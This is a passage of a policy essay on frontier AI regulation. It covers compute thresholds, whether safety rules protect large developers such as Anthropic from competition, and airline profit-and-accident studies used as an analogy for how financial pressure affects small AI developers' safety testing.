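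Opponents of the bill that Newsom vetoed, including Andreessen Horowitz, argued that companies would stop publishing model weights if the law held them responsible for what strangers did with a model. Start-ups that depend on free models would then have to pay for closed ones. SB 53 mostly avoids this problem because it does not make developers liable for other people's misuse.

The most serious complaint is that thresholds stay fixed while computing gets cheaper. In October 2026 David Sacks attacked a draft federal bill that Anthropic was circulating in Congress. The bill would treat models trained with more than 10^25 operations as frontier models, and Sacks wrote that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold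 Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that he argued on November 30 that smaller companies would find the fixed costs harder to absorb. It puts the leading models at around 10^27 operations, a hundred times the proposed threshold.

Sacks is right about the direction, though "eventually" may be a long way off. At the same chip prices, a run of 10^25 operations costs about $14 million, which a well-funded start-up can already afford. If the price of computing halves every two and a half years, the cost of that run will take about eight years to fall to $1.4 million. Legislators could solve the problem by raising the threshold as frontier training runs grow or by adding a revenue test. A $2 million evaluation costs a company with just over $500 million in revenue about 0.4 percent of that revenue, which is little threat to its survival. California already requires its Department of Technology to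 recommend updates to the state's definitions every year from 2027.

### Whether large developers want rules as a moat

Sacks suspects that Anthropic wants rules that its smaller competitors cannot afford to follow. In August 2026 he criticized a proposed body that would test and approve models before release, which he said Amodei supported. He called it a "DMV for AI", after the state offices where Americans queue for driving licenses. *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (Freedom Bunker, 2026), a partisan article, collects his remarks. Waiting for approval would hurt small companies most, because a start-up with a year's cash left would use up a quarter of it during a three-month wait. Sacks is a venture capitalist, so he has his own financial interest in whether such rules are adopted.

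There is evidence that regulation can favor large companies. The economists Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg studied the EU's privacy law, the GDPR, in *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023). Just after the law took effect in May 2018, websites used 15 percent fewer outside technology suppliers for European visitors. They were more likely to drop small suppliers, and concentration in the supplier market rose by 17 percent. The overall effect had faded by the end of 2018, but it lasted among advertising suppliers.

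The main federal bill would work the other way. *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, a newsletter by amuseonx that is wary of regulation, acknowledges that the FRONTIER Act puts its heaviest duty on "very large" developers, those with revenue above $5 billion that have spent at least $10 billion on AI development in the past three years. Only they would have to hire a licensed organization to judge whether their safety frameworks are adequate. Large developers below that level would need a yearly audit. Because this requirement would cost Anthropic money and leave its smaller rivals exempt, it would be a poor way to protect Anthropic from competition.

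amuseonx worries instead about a shortage of auditors. If only three firms were qualified and each appointment took nine months, a new lab that had just become large enough to need an audit might run out of money while it waited. The bill would have the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programs for Congress, check the market for such bottlenecks every year.

Anthropic's draft bill is harder to judge. The company spent more on lobbying Congress in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, according to Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026). Yet the draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or doing more than $1 billion of damage. In *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*,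 thezvi complains that the draft would override important state laws and provide too little enforcement in return. He thinks Anthropic fears rules that officials might enforce against it more than it wants rules for everyone. Anthropic's head of federal affairs replied that preemption should be narrow and that the company would revise the wording, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*.

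Sacks and thezvi both accuse Anthropic of protecting its business, but they disagree about how. Both could be right if the draft combined a low threshold with weak enforcement, because paperwork costs small companies more relative to their size, and weak enforcement puts little burden on the largest ones.

If rules do keep challengers out, repealing them would let more in. That could lower prices and spread the benefits of AI more widely. It would also add competitors to the AI race, and most formal models of that race predict that danger increases with the number of competitors.

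### Airline profits and accidents

Airline data can be used to test whether financial pressure makes companies less safe, and whether small companies respond more strongly. Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, studied 35 American passenger airlines from 1957 to 1986. She compared each airline's accident rate with its operating margin in the previous year, so that the cost of an accident could not have lowered the margin. She also controlled for flight length, the airline's experience, international flights and the difficult conditions in Alaska.

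More profitable airlines had fewer accidents. When an airline's margin was 7.6 percentage points higher, its expected accident rate was 7.4 percent lower, or 3.17 accidents per million departures instead of 3.42. This estimate narrowly misses statistical significance. But the relationship was stronger and clearer when Rose compared each airline only with itself in other years, so good management, which might produce both profits and safety, is unlikely to explain the result.

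Rose then divided the airlines by size. The estimated effect of profit on accidents was two to three times as large for small airlines as for airlines in general, and there was no clear effect for large ones. Accidents are so rare that these differences could be due to chance, so she also looked at incidents, which are hazardous events that stop short of an accident, such as a near collision. There were about 87 incidents per million departures in the 1980s, compared with about three accidents.

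| Airlines | Change in reported incidents when the margin rises by one percentage point, 1981 to 1986 |
|---|---|
| Small | 4 to 8 percent fewer |
| Medium | 2 to 3 percent fewer |
| Large | About 1 percent more |

These differences between the groups are too large to be chance. But airlines report their own incidents, and a careful airline may report more of them, which might explain the odd result for large airlines. Rose argues that self-reporting probably does not explain the result for small airlines, because if low-profit airlines hid their incidents, the data would make them look safer than they were.

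Rose found that safety depended more on profits at small airlines than at larger ones. At a profit margin of zero, accident rates did not differ significantly between small, medium and large airlines. She suggests that small airlines had more freedom to cut spending on safety, perhaps because the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) supervised the largest airlines more closely. She also suggests that the agency could use the link between profits and safety to decide where to send its inspectors.

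A later study of 133 American airlines between 1990 and 2007, by Peter Madsen of Brigham Young University, found a more complicated pattern. Airlines were safest when their finances were much better or much worse than in the recent past. An airline close to its profit target may be tempted to save a little on safety to reach it, while one far below the target has nothing to gain from a small saving. The AI equivalent of the airline close to its target would be a start-up a few weeks from a launch date it has promised its investors.

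Rose also found no rise in the risk of accidents after Congress freed airlines in 1978 to set their own fares and choose their own routes, although critics had expected competition to make them neglect safety. But Congress had left the FAA's safety rules in place, just as nuclear safety rules stayed in place when states deregulated electricity. Even the small airlines in Rose's study were among the larger companies in their industry and had to meet the FAA's rules. Most small AI developers have no equivalent safety regulator, so falling profits could affect their testing more than one would expect from Rose's figures.
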